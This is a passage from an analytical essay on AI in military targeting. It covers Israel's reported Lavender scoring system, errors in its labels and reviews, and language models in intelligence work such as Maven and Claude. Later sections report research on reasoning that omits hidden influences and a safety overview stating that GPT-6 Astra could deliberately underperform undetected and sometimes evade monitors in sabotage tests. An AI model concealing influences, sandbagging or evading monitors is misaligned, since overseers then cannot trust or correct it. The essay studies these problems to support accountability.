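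## Lavender: scoring the people of Gaza

During the war that followed the Hamas-led attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, Israeli intelligence officers reportedly accepted a program's recommendations about real people as quickly as the volunteers in those experiments judged pictures of aircraft. The fullest account is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), for which the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six officers who had worked with AI targeting. They told him that a program called Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of the smaller Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny using any such program.

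### Six officers and a denial

All six officers are anonymous. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) is based on the same interviews, which Abraham shared with the newspaper before publication, so it doesn't independently confirm their accounts. The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people later that year, and three of them described Lavender's scores in much the same way. Most of the names are secret, so some of these people may also have talked to Abraham.

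The IDF told the Guardian that it has no AI that identifies militants or "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It said Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack.

This is hard to reconcile with a talk that one of its officers gave at a Tel Aviv University conference in February 2023. The officer, "Colonel Yoav", ran the data science and AI centre of the signals intelligence unit 8200. According to The Jerusalem Post, he described starting from known groups, finding their close personal connections, calculating features and ranking the results. He said that new digital methods had helped produce 200 targets during the war in Gaza in May 2021. In a recording that +972 obtained, he added that his unit sets the threshold and that people make the final decisions. Human Rights Watch (2024)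 believes that he was describing Lavender or another tool built on the same technology.

The IDF told the Guardian that it used no predictive system at all. Lavender may really be a database that stores scores calculated by a separate program, but the denial seems to cover that program too. The IDF may have stopped using the 2021 tool, or it may not regard a ranking as a prediction. A longer IDF account (2024, updated October 2026) denies only that its tools select targets autonomously, which does not rule out a score that an analyst must check. Human Rights Watch sent the military detailed questions in May 2024 and had received no answer when it published its findings that September.

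The rest of this section follows the officers' account to see what it would mean if it is accurate.

### Features that change meaning in a war

Yossi Sariel, who later commanded Unit 8200, wrote a book under a pen name about building a "target machine". His examples of suspicious features include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months, and changing addresses often. He doesn't mention Lavender, but the Washington Post's sources listed similar features for it, along with being named in Hamas files.

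Two of these features probably became much less informative within days of the war's start. On 13 October 2023 the IDF ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to move south. Suppose, using invented figures, that 30 per cent of fighters and 3 per cent of other people had recently changed address before the war. A recent move was then ten times as common among fighters as among other people. If 70 per cent of both groups moved in October, the feature no longer distinguished them. A model trained on the earlier data would still have raised the score of everyone who had been displaced, unless its engineers retrained it or removed the feature. The Guardian's sources said that Unit 8200 refined the algorithm during the first weeks of the war, but did not say whether it made this correction.

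### Learning from known members

An army training such a model has a list of known militants but no list of confirmed civilians. Everyone else is unlabelled, including some fighters whom nobody has found yet. Human Rights Watch identifies the method in Colonel Yoav's presentation as positive-unlabelled learning, which is designed for this kind of data. The organisation's analysis loosely equates unlabelled examples with negative ones, but the method was developed to handle the difference between them.

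An ordinary model can learn to separate the labelled people from the unlabelled. For someone with a record *x*, it then estimates the labelled probability, the chance that a person with that record is on the list of known militants. This is lower than the chance that he is a fighter, because the list is incomplete. The simplest correction is

$$\text{true probability}=\frac{\text{labelled probability}}{\text{share of positives labelled}}$$

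The positives are all the fighters, known and unknown. Suppose the army has labelled 40 per cent of them. If 300 of every 1,000 people with a certain record are on the list of known fighters, the probability that someone with that record is labelled is 0.30, and the probability that they are a fighter is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. So 750 of the 1,000 should be fighters, including 450 of the 700 who are not on the list.

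A new suspect is always one of those 700. His chance of being a fighter is 450 out of 700, or 64 per cent, because the army has already removed the known fighters from the group. An analyst who reads 0.75 beside an unlabelled man's name would overestimate the chance that he is a fighter.

The army also has to guess what share of all fighters it has labelled, which depends on how many there are. The Guardian cites pre-war American and Israeli estimates that Hamas's armed wing had 25,000 to 30,000 members. If the army had labelled 12,000 of them (another invented number), that would be 40 per cent of 30,000 or 48 per cent of 25,000, and the corrected probability would be 0.75 or 0.625. A threshold of 70 would include the man under the higher estimate and exclude him under the lower one.

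### When the army found its known members through the same features

The formula assumes that every label is right and that a fighter's chance of being on the list does not depend on his record. The second assumption fails if the army found the known members by looking for the features the model now uses.

Suppose that analysts had been watching certain WhatsApp groups. They have labelled 70 per cent of the fighters in those groups but only 10 per cent of the fighters outside them. Take 1,000 people of each kind whose records are otherwise alike:

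| | In a watched group | Not in one |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 400 | 400 |
| Fighters already labelled | 280 | 40 |
| Labelled probability | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Result of dividing by 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| True probability | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| True probability for unlabelled people | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The army has labelled 320 of 800 fighters, so the figure of 40 per cent is correct on average. But the formula makes membership of a watched group look like strong evidence that someone is a fighter, when it is no evidence at all. The last row shows that unlabelled people in the watched groups are less than half as likely to be fighters as unlabelled people elsewhere, because the analysts have already found most of the fighters in those groups. Among unlabelled people, the model therefore directs more suspicion at those who are less likely to be fighters.

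No public source gives the IDF's formula, and engineers can use more elaborate corrections if they know how the army found each member. But the assumption would probably fail under the conditions the sources describe. A senior officer whom +972 calls B. said Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war. The known members were then presumably more senior or more closely watched than the junior men Lavender was supposed to find, and they may have used their phones differently.

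An army could test for this with labels from another source. If it had captured a membership roll, for instance, it could keep those names out of the training data and see how highly the model scored them. It would have to leave any feature based on captured files out of the model, or the test would be circular.

### Civil defence workers in the training data

One of +972's sources, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. He said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers, who put out fires and dig survivors from rubble. The Guardian cautions that neither +972 nor its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, specifies the kinds of training data used, so the number of such workers in the data is unknown.

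Labelling even a few civil defence workers as "operatives" could change what the model learns. In an invented example, 1,000 of 100,000 phone users are labelled fighters, and the only feature is whether a user's phone reached a bombed building within an hour of the strike. This is true of 1,000 users, including 10 of the fighters. The engineers then add 100 civil defence workers to the list of "operatives", and it is true of 80 of them.

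| | Labelled probability with the feature | Labelled probability without it |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters only | 10 / 1,000 = 1% | 990 / 99,000 = 1% |
| With civil defence workers added | 90 / 1,000 = 9% | 1,010 / 99,000 = 1.02% |

The feature is useless with the original labels because it is equally common among fighters and everybody else. With the new labels, it makes someone about nine times as likely to resemble an "operative", although fighters' behaviour has not changed. The model will raise the scores of civil defence workers who were not in the training data, as well as those of ambulance drivers, reporters, and men who run to a collapsed house because their parents lived in it.

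The source drew the same conclusion about communication patterns. He argued that even someone who thought these workers deserved to die should worry about training the program on them, because it would then be more likely to select other civilians by mistake.

The engineers could measure the damage by removing all the ministry's employees from the training data at once, as with the lying informer's ten names, then retraining the model and counting how many people fell below the threshold.

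### Two ways to lengthen the list

Four of the six officers said that at one stage Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people, which B. called a peak. He said the number changed constantly because it depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". Superiors shouted at the officers to bring them more targets, and B. said that on days without enough, "we attacked at a lower threshold".

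These remarks describe two changes that an investigator would need to separate. Lowering the threshold adds people with lower scores from the same model. Broadening the definition of an operative changes who counts as a correct match, and if the engineers also change the labels, everyone's score changes. B. said that under broader definitions the machine "started bringing us all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers". An investigator could therefore compare lists from two different weeks only if somebody had recorded the threshold, definition and model version for each.

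Another source asked whether the term covered someone who helped Hamas without a salary, or someone who had left it. On Melzer's reading of the law, neither is a member of a fighting force unless he has a continuous combat function. Police officers and rescue workers, on the same reading, do not have that function merely because Hamas runs their ministry.

The IDF told the Guardian that its legal definition of a target did not change during the war. The officers say that the army used to reserve attacks on individuals in their homes for senior commanders, and extended them after 7 October to every member of the armed wings. Both accounts could be true, because low rank does not protect a fighter in law. The army could not include civil defence workers on the same grounds.

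### What the 10 per cent error measured

According to +972's sources, Lavender was only an auxiliary tool until about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff then checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected and found that it was right about their affiliation with Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. After this check, the army approved its widespread use.

This is a precision of 90 per cent. If it held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were listed by mistake. A false alarm rate of only 0.16 per cent would produce that many errors in a population of 2.3 million. Such high precision is more believable for Lavender than it would have been for SKYNET, because fighters were far more common in Gaza than couriers were in Pakistan.

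If the staff checked 300 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the error rate runs from roughly 7 to 13 per cent, or about 2,400 to 5,000 people on a list of 37,000. That range reflects only chance in sampling, and applying the error rate to the whole list raises larger problems.

The threshold for being listed changed over time. Suppose the list had 20,000 names when the staff took their sample, and 90 per cent were correct. Suppose lowering the threshold then added 17,000 names, of which 70 per cent were correct. The complete list would contain 7,100 errors, or 19 per cent, and nobody would know without taking another sample.

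The staff also seem to have checked for affiliation with Hamas, which is broader than membership of its armed wing. +972 uses both descriptions, and in one place writes that the 10 per cent were not members of the military wing at all. If the checkers used the same loose definition as the people who trained the model, they would have counted a flagged civil defence worker as a success. The two newspapers also do not report what evidence the staff compared the selections with. If the staff used the phone records behind the scores, they would mostly have been confirming that the program had processed those records correctly.

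Ninety per cent of 37,000 is 33,300 people, but pre-war estimates put Hamas's armed wing at 30,000 members at most. By those estimates, even if Lavender had found every member, at least 3,300 of its correct selections were people outside the armed wing. Islamic Jihad's fighters could account for the difference, as could a definition that included police officers and ministry employees. The estimates could also have been too low.

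The sample measured whether the program had picked the right names, but B. said that most of the program's mistakes arose because a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or "just a random man". If the file correctly described the phone's original owner, an affiliation check might have passed it even though the army tracked and bombed whoever was carrying the phone.

### Twenty seconds and a man's voice

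After the approval, the sources said, officers were not required to examine why the machine had chosen someone or to look at the raw intelligence. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, did dozens a day, and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". His only remaining check was that the target was male, which he could tell from a voice. Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women in their armed wings, so a woman's voice meant the machine had probably made a mistake.

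This check can catch the mistake when a fighter has given his phone to his wife, but not when he has given it to his brother. It passes every civilian man whom the model wrongly flagged. If 10 of every 100 flagged people were flagged by mistake and 2 of those 10 are women, removing the women leaves 8 mistakes among 98 people, so the error rate falls from 10 per cent to about 8 per cent.

The Washington Post reports longer vetting, of between three minutes and five hours. It also reports that soldiers initially needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, and that this requirement dropped to one at the start of the war. One soldier told the newspaper that poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating the prediction, and another person confirmed that at certain times the only check was whether the target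 was male. Practice probably differed between units and from week to week. The 20-second figure is one officer's description of his own work and may not have been typical.

The IDF says that a trained analyst must always identify the target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and a commander then decides on the strike after assessing the expected harm to civilians in each case. The IDF is describing its rules, while the officers are describing what they did, so both accounts could be accurate. A log of when each analyst opened and closed each file would settle much of the disagreement, but only the IDF could have one.

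The IDF says that when its tool Habsora ("the Gospel") suggests a building, analysts independently examine the basis for the suggestion. For Lavender, it says only that a person's inclusion in the database cannot be the sole basis for identifying him as a target. An analyst could meet that condition by adding one more piece of evidence, without asking why the program had listed him.

One officer defended the short reviews by saying that "in war, there is no time to incriminate every target". Reviewing 37,000 files takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, and 37,000 hours at an hour each. The Washington Post reports that the army's target centre had about 300 soldiers early in the war, who could have completed the hour-long reviews in roughly twelve ten-hour days. They had other work, including Habsora's buildings, and not all of them were analysts. Still, the calculation suggests that the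 lack of hour-long reviews reflected the army's priorities more than a shortage of time.

B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a serious argument, since grief and anger distort judgement. But the people who chose the labels, the threshold and the permitted harm to bystanders were living through the same weeks, so grief and anger could have affected their choices too, and the program applied those choices to everyone.

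### Where's Daddy?

Because a score does not include a person's location, officers entered names into tracking programs to find out where to strike, the sources said, including one called "Where's Daddy?". That program followed thousands of people at once and alerted an officer when one of them entered his family's house. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function, but could not confirm any other technical details. The organization also argues that phone location data alone is not accurate enough to place a particular person in a building.

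At first the officers reportedly tracked several thousand people, such as members of Hamas's special forces and anyone who had entered Israel on 7 October. Later, one source said, they tracked everyone Lavender had marked. Another recalled adding about 1,200 people to the tracking list on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. An investigator asking why the army attacked one of those 1,200 would need to know why the officer added him as much as the man's score, and no explanation of the model would include that reason.

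The alert could also be out of date. In the complete text of +972's report, which Green Social Thought republished, a source describes a target who was at home at 8 p.m. The air force bombed the house at 3 a.m., after he had moved elsewhere with his family, and two other families with children were in the building. Errors at different stages add up. If 90 per cent of the names are right, the right man has the phone in 90 per cent of those cases, and he is still at home in 80 per cent of what remains, then 65 per cent of the strikes reach a fighter. (The last two percentages are invented.)

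Two sources said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians with each junior target, so one wrong score could lead to many deaths. The IDF denies setting such limits by category.

+972's sources said that in earlier wars in Gaza, Israeli intelligence routinely checked after each strike on a human target whether the target had been killed and how many civilians had died. They said it dropped this step for junior men marked by AI. If so, the army lost its best way to find out how often the scores were wrong. A yearbook article on Israel's military AI (IEMed, 2025) also lists the lack of assessments after operations as a concern.

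Nobody outside the army knows how many of the 37,000 it attacked. B. spoke of thousands, and the IDF "outright rejects" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. The officers' chronology is also inconsistent. They date the approval of Lavender's lists to about two weeks into the war, but one of them, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two. If E. is right, the period in which officers followed the lists automatically may have been short.

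### What an attribution could have exposed

The Washington Post reports that an analyst could double-click on a prediction to see the information behind it, which might have been a feature attribution or simply a folder of intercepts. Human Rights Watch calls such programs "impossible to check, source, or verify". That seems too strong, since the IDF could calculate attributions for almost any model it had built. Outsiders don't have the model or the data they would need to do this.

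+972's sources named several kinds of people whom Lavender wrongly flagged. The features in the middle column below are plausible guesses.

| Person wrongly flagged | What an attribution might show | What someone would still have to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Civil defence worker | Many points for night calls and trips to bombed buildings | His job |
| Militant's relative | Most points from calls with one number | Whether they were family calls |
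| Man with the same name and nickname as a militant | Most points from an entry in Hamas files | Whether the birth dates match |
| User of a phone that once belonged to a militant | Many points for old contacts | Who has the phone now, and since when |

A reviewer with 20 seconds and no duty to look any further would gain little from such a list.

Analysts could also have used attributions without spending time on each file. Suppose they had added up the contributions across all 37,000 people and found that trips to bombed buildings supplied the largest share of the score for 2,000 of them. Checking 20 of those cases might have revealed a group of rescue workers. The staff who checked the original sample could also have compared the attributions of the 10 per cent they judged wrong with those of the rest. Errors with a common cause can often be removed together, but an officer who treats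 mistakes "statistically", as one source put it, accepts them as unavoidable.

But an attribution would have made the effect of bad labels look like a legitimate reason. "Trips to bombed buildings: 22 points" would be a faithful explanation of a model trained on civil defence workers, but a reviewer could easily take it to mean that fighters gather at such places. The reviewer would have to examine the training data to discover the mistake. An attribution also couldn't show that a man had left Hamas, or that a superior had lowered the threshold that morning.

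An explanation of a person's score might not have reached the commander who gave the order. Former senior officials told The Washington Post that reports to commanders did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or from human sources. "Everything was treated as the same," one said. Commanders who relied on these reports might not have known that there was a score they could ask to have explained.

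### What later accounts have added

The Washington Post's investigation has probably added the most to +972's account, because it includes new testimony about the scoring, the weakened rule on corroboration and the reports to commanders. It also describes how soldiers used facial recognition to compare pictures of people in their homes with pictures of Hamas members in the Lavender database. A soldier said the matches seemed accurate, but some of his colleagues worried that nobody had confirmed that the people were still active members. Even an accurate match does not show whether the database is right to label someone a Hamas member. Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* examines the combination of Lavender and facial recognition under the law of targeting and describes it as eroding civilian protection.

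Legal scholars still take most of their facts about the system from the journalists' interviews. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* shows how much depends on those interviews. Its author had first argued that Habsora played a more limited part in targeting than reports suggested, but then found that the reporting on Lavender challenged many of those assumptions, and concluded that the evidence pointed to speed more than accuracy.

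In its most recent official account, updated in October 2026, the IDF says that it regularly updates the Lavender database and verifies its data, and that the tools reduce the risk of error. The account includes no error rates, thresholds or results from the sample that +972's sources described. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The IDF and the officers mainly disagree about how carefully people checked the results, and the IDF holds the records that could resolve the dispute.

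## Language models that summarise intelligence and suggest targets

An officer who had used Lavender told the Associated Press (AP), for an investigation in February 2025, that its rankings drew partly on intercepted phone calls. Before a program can use what someone said in a call, the speech must be transcribed and often translated. Armies now use commercial AI for some of this work, including large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. An analyst can ask such a model to translate a call, summarise a hundred reports, or suggest what to attack.

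### Free text instead of a table

SKYNET's analysts worked with 80 features, so a reviewer with access could have listed every input, changed one and run the model again. A language model's input is whatever text the analyst's software retrieves, rather than a fixed list of features, and three of the retrieved reports may repeat the same informer's claim in different words. The output also depends on how the analyst phrased the question and on what the model learned in training, so it may include a statement about a man that didn't come from any of the documents.

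Unlike a score, which is a single number, a summary can contain many claims, each with a different origin. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same question can produce one summary in which a man "met" a commander and another in which he "may have met" him. To reconstruct a summary, an investigator needs the exact question, the retrieved documents, the model version and settings, and the original recordings behind any transcript.

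### Commercial AI and Israeli intercepts

AP's reporters reviewed internal company data and interviewed six current and former members of the Israeli army and 14 current and former employees of American technology companies, most of them anonymously. According to the company data, the army's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology in March 2024 was nearly 200 times higher than before the week leading up to the Hamas attack. The army relied heavily on transcription and translation tools and on OpenAI models, though the data don't identify the models.

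The account of how officers used these tools comes mainly from an unnamed intelligence officer. He said the army used Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to transcribe and translate calls, texts and audio messages, which it could then cross-check with its own targeting systems. He searched the text for patterns, such as people giving each other directions.

The army repeated to AP that its analysts examine targets independently, but declined to answer detailed questions about commercial AI. OpenAI said it had no partnership with Israel's military. Microsoft at first declined to comment. Nearly three months later, according to Fortune, it acknowledged supplying the army with AI but said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza.

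### How "payment" could become a weapon part

In Arabic, the word for the grip on a rocket launcher's tube is also the word for "payment". An intelligence officer told AP that a program once mistranslated it and that the person checking the translation missed the mistake at first. The officer happened to be there and caught it. Otherwise, he said, the army could have added people who were talking about payments to its target lists.

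In this table, the caller is Idris, the invented phone repairer, who is asking a customer to bring the payment on Thursday. AP's source described only the translation error and the failed check, so the later stages are hypothetical.

| Stage | What the army would have | How someone could catch the error |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Idris asking for a payment | An Arabic speaker listens to the call |
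| Transcript | The right Arabic word, which has two meanings | A reader looks at the sentences around it |
| Translation | "Bring the grip on Thursday" | A second translator works from the Arabic |
| Search | The call listed under weapon parts | An analyst checks a sample of the results |
| Idris's file | "Discussed rocket launcher parts" | A reviewer opens the recording as well as the summary |
| Nomination | A higher score, or a place on a list | A reviewer removes the call and sees whether he is still listed |

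The army told AP that an Arabic-speaking officer must review any translated conversation used to identify a target. But the officers said that hearing the original audio, or even seeing a translated transcript, takes an extra step. A reviewer who skips that step and reads only the fluent Hebrew sentence has little reason to doubt the translation.

A program can also repeat the same mistake in thousands of calls. After finding the error in Idris's file, the army would need to search for every other call where the program translated the word as "grip".

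The officer also described a classification error. The system had treated a spreadsheet titled "finals" as a list of potential militants, but it was an exam list with the names of at least 1,000 students. He said the spreadsheet was the only incriminating evidence in several people's files. He caught this mistake too, and AP does not connect either error to a strike.

AP investigated a November 2023 strike in which an Israeli aircraft hit a car in southern Lebanon, killing three girls and their grandmother, but could not establish what part AI had played. An intelligence officer thought AI had probably pinpointed a house that the car later left, but said the error could have happened at any point. A military spokesperson denied that the army had used AI during the strike itself and refused to say whether AI had helped select the target.

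### Maven and Claude in the war with Iran

The American military's Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, puts drone video, satellite images, intercepted signals and documents on one map. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how image-recognition models draw boxes around possible targets. A user can select one, compare the available weapons and order a strike from the same screen. In 2024, the American command responsible for the Middle East fed 179 data sources into Maven.

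Language models let users ask questions about documents in ordinary English and look for patterns in thousands of detections. The models have come from Anthropic, which makes Claude. Palantir announced in 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks, and its chief executive said in March 2026 that its products were integrated with Anthropic's. Some of CSIS's details about the language tools, however, come from unpublished Palantir documents.

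Claude's role in the war is less certain. The Washington Post's report, reprinted in The News as *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), connects Maven and Claude with the 1,000 targets American forces struck in the first 24 hours. According to The Decoder's summary of the same reporting, the system suggested hundreds of targets, supplied coordinates and ranked them by importance. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior American officials who said Maven had identified priority targets and helped choose weapons. An unnamed official quoted in a book on the project said language models made targeting five times faster.

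These accounts do not make clear whether Claude found a target, summarised reports about a target that an image model had found, or only ranked a list. An investigator would need different records in each case. The accounts also describe places with coordinates, whereas the errors AP described were in individual people's files.

The Pentagon says that people decide. Admiral Cooper said so about this war, and in the official demonstrations a user selects the target and orders the strike. A model could still have suggested the target and written the summary that the user read. The figure of 1,000 targets does not show how long anyone spent on each, since planners could have reviewed many of them before the war.

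CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous. Its main evidence is an exercise in which about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war, but it gives no figures on wrong targets. Defense One (2026) warns that faster deployment threatens to overwhelm planners' ability to validate data, a worry that grew after the strike on a school in Minab. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* describes a similar risk as these tools become routine.

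Investigators may also find it hard to reproduce Claude's output. Rerunning a summary from March 2026 would require the version of Claude that produced it, which the Pentagon may no longer be able to access. In 2026 Anthropic refused to remove contract terms that restricted Claude's use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, a label Anthropic is challenging in court, and President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude within six months.

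### Following a citation

The simplest way to trace a summary is to have the program attach a source document to each claim. A reviewer can then check whether the document supports the claim. Even if it does, the model may have written the claim from memory or from another report and then attached a document that fitted. Some researchers try to improve citations by rewarding a model when removing the cited text changes its answer, according to *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026).

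In Idris's case the citation would lead to the translated call, which does mention a grip. The reviewer would find the mistake only if the citation also linked to the Arabic text and the recording. A list of citations also omits any documents the model did not use. If the software had retrieved a receipt from the repair shop but the summary left it out, the reviewer would need the full list of retrieved documents to notice the omission.

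### Removing a passage

A more direct test is to delete a passage and see how the model's output changes. The model gives every possible continuation a probability, so a program can calculate how likely a particular sentence *Y* is with all the documents *C*, and again without passage *c*<sub>i</sub>:

$$s_i=\log p(Y\mid C)-\log p(Y\mid C\setminus c_i)$$

A high score means that the sentence becomes less likely when the passage is gone. Suppose the model wrote "Idris supplies weapon parts" after reading the translated call and an analyst's report that repeated it. (The numbers are invented.)

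| Documents the model receives | Probability of the sentence | Removal score |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 80% | – |
| Only the report | 78% | 0.03 for the call |
| Only the call | 78% | 0.03 for the report |
| Neither | 5% | 2.77 for the pair |

Removing either document alone seems to make no difference, because the other contains the same claim. A reviewer who tested them one at a time might conclude that the model had invented the accusation. Removing everything from one source together avoids this mistake, as it does with the lying informer's ten names.

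ContextCite removes many random combinations of passages and fits a weighted sum to the results, much as LIME does for tables. It needs many runs. *Tokengeist* (2026) applied it to conversations with a median length of 77 sentences but made only 64 removals, which is too few to determine every sentence's weight. The method then gives most sentences a weight of zero, which may mean only that they weren't tested enough.

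A passage can also score near zero because the model has already learned its contents. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) compared how four removal-based and related methods ranked passages before and after they had trained a model on the relevant knowledge. In one set of results, for Llama 3 8B, agreement between the two rankings was 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical. Trinh and colleagues call such scores unfaithful, which seems a little harsh because a model that has learned a fact does depend less on a passage that repeats it. Still, a reviewer should not discard a document as irrelevant just because its score is low.

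### Checking the written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. If Idris's summary came with the line "the call mentions a launcher grip, so he may supply weapons", a reviewer would know what to check. But something the reasoning never mentions can still influence the answer. Researchers have measured how often this happens, though none of the experiments below tested a fielded targeting system.

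In the usual test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this with six kinds of hint. When the models switched, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time, and the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, did so 39 per cent of the time.

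*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases with text hints, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of those cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent.

| Hint | Answers changed | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| "You gave this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% |
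| A professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's data | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The lowest rate may be partly an artefact of answers that changed by chance. With another hint, which only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, 186 answers changed. If about that many of the 650 switches in the first row also happened by chance, there was no influence to report in those cases, and the true rate would be nearer 50 per cent.

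DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8 per cent in Young's test, almost twice Anthropic's figure. Young gives three likely reasons: more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A second judging method applied to the same 10,276 cases gave an overall rate of 82.6 per cent instead of 69.7, so these percentages depend on how the answers are judged and are not fixed rates of a model's honesty.

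Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for words related to the hint. These words appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress acknowledgement of the hint, but the models were told only to select an answer, so many may just have kept their answers short. Either way, an army that stores only the finished summary loses much of the useful evidence.

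### Influences that arrive in documents

In those tests the hint was part of the question. When a model searches intelligence files, a misleading influence is more likely to come from a retrieved document. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) found that models' reasoning is less likely to mention an influence from a retrieved document than one in the question.

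They gave 15 models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with signs that the user had a particular political or ethical preference. The signs came either in the user's message or in the result of a search, and either as a plain summary or as raw emails, notes or browsing history. Whenever an answer followed the preference, another model checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to do so. The share of all answers that followed it silently is

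$$\text{silent}=\text{followed}\times(1-\text{stated})$$

If half the answers follow the preference and the decision to follow it appears in the reasoning for 60 per cent of those, 20 per cent of all answers follow it silently. Silent following was 3 to 21 percentage points more common for all 15 models when the preference came from a search result. The decision also appeared in the reasoning less often when the model had to infer the preference from raw documents.

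In a targeting system, the raw document might be an email in which a commander is already sure that Idris is a fighter. The email could lead a model to write a more damning summary without recording the email's influence. The comparison is limited because the experiment concerned preferences rather than facts, and Claude was not among the 15 models.

One possible remedy is to instruct the model to name every source that shaped its answer. This instruction narrowed the gap between search results and user messages for seven models and widened it for four. For some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models silently followed user messages more often, which is not an improvement.

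Gema and colleagues also had another AI, GPT-5.6-Luna, look for answers that followed a preference. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.71 and 0.73. Access to the reasoning improved its score by 0.01 to 0.02 when the preference was in the user's message, but did not detectably improve it when the preference came from a search.

### Does leaving out a hint make an explanation false?

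Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that these tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Any short account has to omit something. They separated a hint's effect through the written reasoning from its effect that bypasses the reasoning, and found that the reasoning can carry some of the hint's influence even when it never mentions the hint.

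They also generated many explanations for each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the small model Gemma 3 4B had a close to 90 per cent chance of mentioning it in at least one of 16 explanations. For two other models, the chance stayed below 50 per cent. Generating more explanations hardly raised the chance when the hint was in the question's data or in a pattern of black squares.

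Their distinction between unfaithful and incomplete explanations is right, but a test that allows 16 attempts is easy to pass. A hint that appears in only 13 per cent of explanations has about an 89 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 16, and an analyst normally reads only one. Whichever label applies, the omission is harmful for a reviewer because the commander's email stays hidden. It therefore makes sense to run a contested summary many times and look for influences that appear in only a few of the explanations.

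### A stronger model that is harder to monitor

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra acknowledged that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can better control its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks.

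These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. The company found no sign that Astra hides coded messages in ordinary-looking text, and says it breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. The findings still matter for armies because OpenAI is among the companies that have agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks, although it is unclear whose models will replace Claude in Maven. An army that switches to a more capable model would have to test again how much the model's reasoning reveals.

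### Looking inside the model

OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its written reasoning. Researchers can, for example, study the numbers inside the network while it produces an answer. Zaman and Srivastava used the logit lens, which translates these numbers into words at successive layers, so researchers can look for traces of a hint that the written reasoning omits.

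A probe is a small classifier that learns to detect something from the same internal numbers. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) uses probes to tell whether an answer came from the supplied text or from the model's memory. When a model could answer from memory and received an unrelated passage, the probe classified 92 per cent of answers as coming from memory. When both sources were sufficient, it classified 87.1 per cent as coming from the text. This is consistent with the near-zero removal scores that Trinh and colleagues found, because a model may use a passage and still give the same answer from memory once the passage is removed.

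In a targeting summary, such a probe could flag a claim about Idris that came from what the model learned in training about men like him rather than from his file. But the probe only detects a pattern in the model's internal numbers that correlates with one source or the other. To show that the pattern affects the answer, a researcher has to change those numbers and see whether the answer changes.

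These tests require access to the network's weights, which Anthropic does not publish for Claude, so an outside investigator would need the company's help. An army could run them itself on a model with public weights. It need not store the internal numbers for every summary, because it could recalculate them later if it had kept the weights, the documents and the exact text of the question and answer.

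## Two American strikes with incomplete records: al-Qaim and Minab

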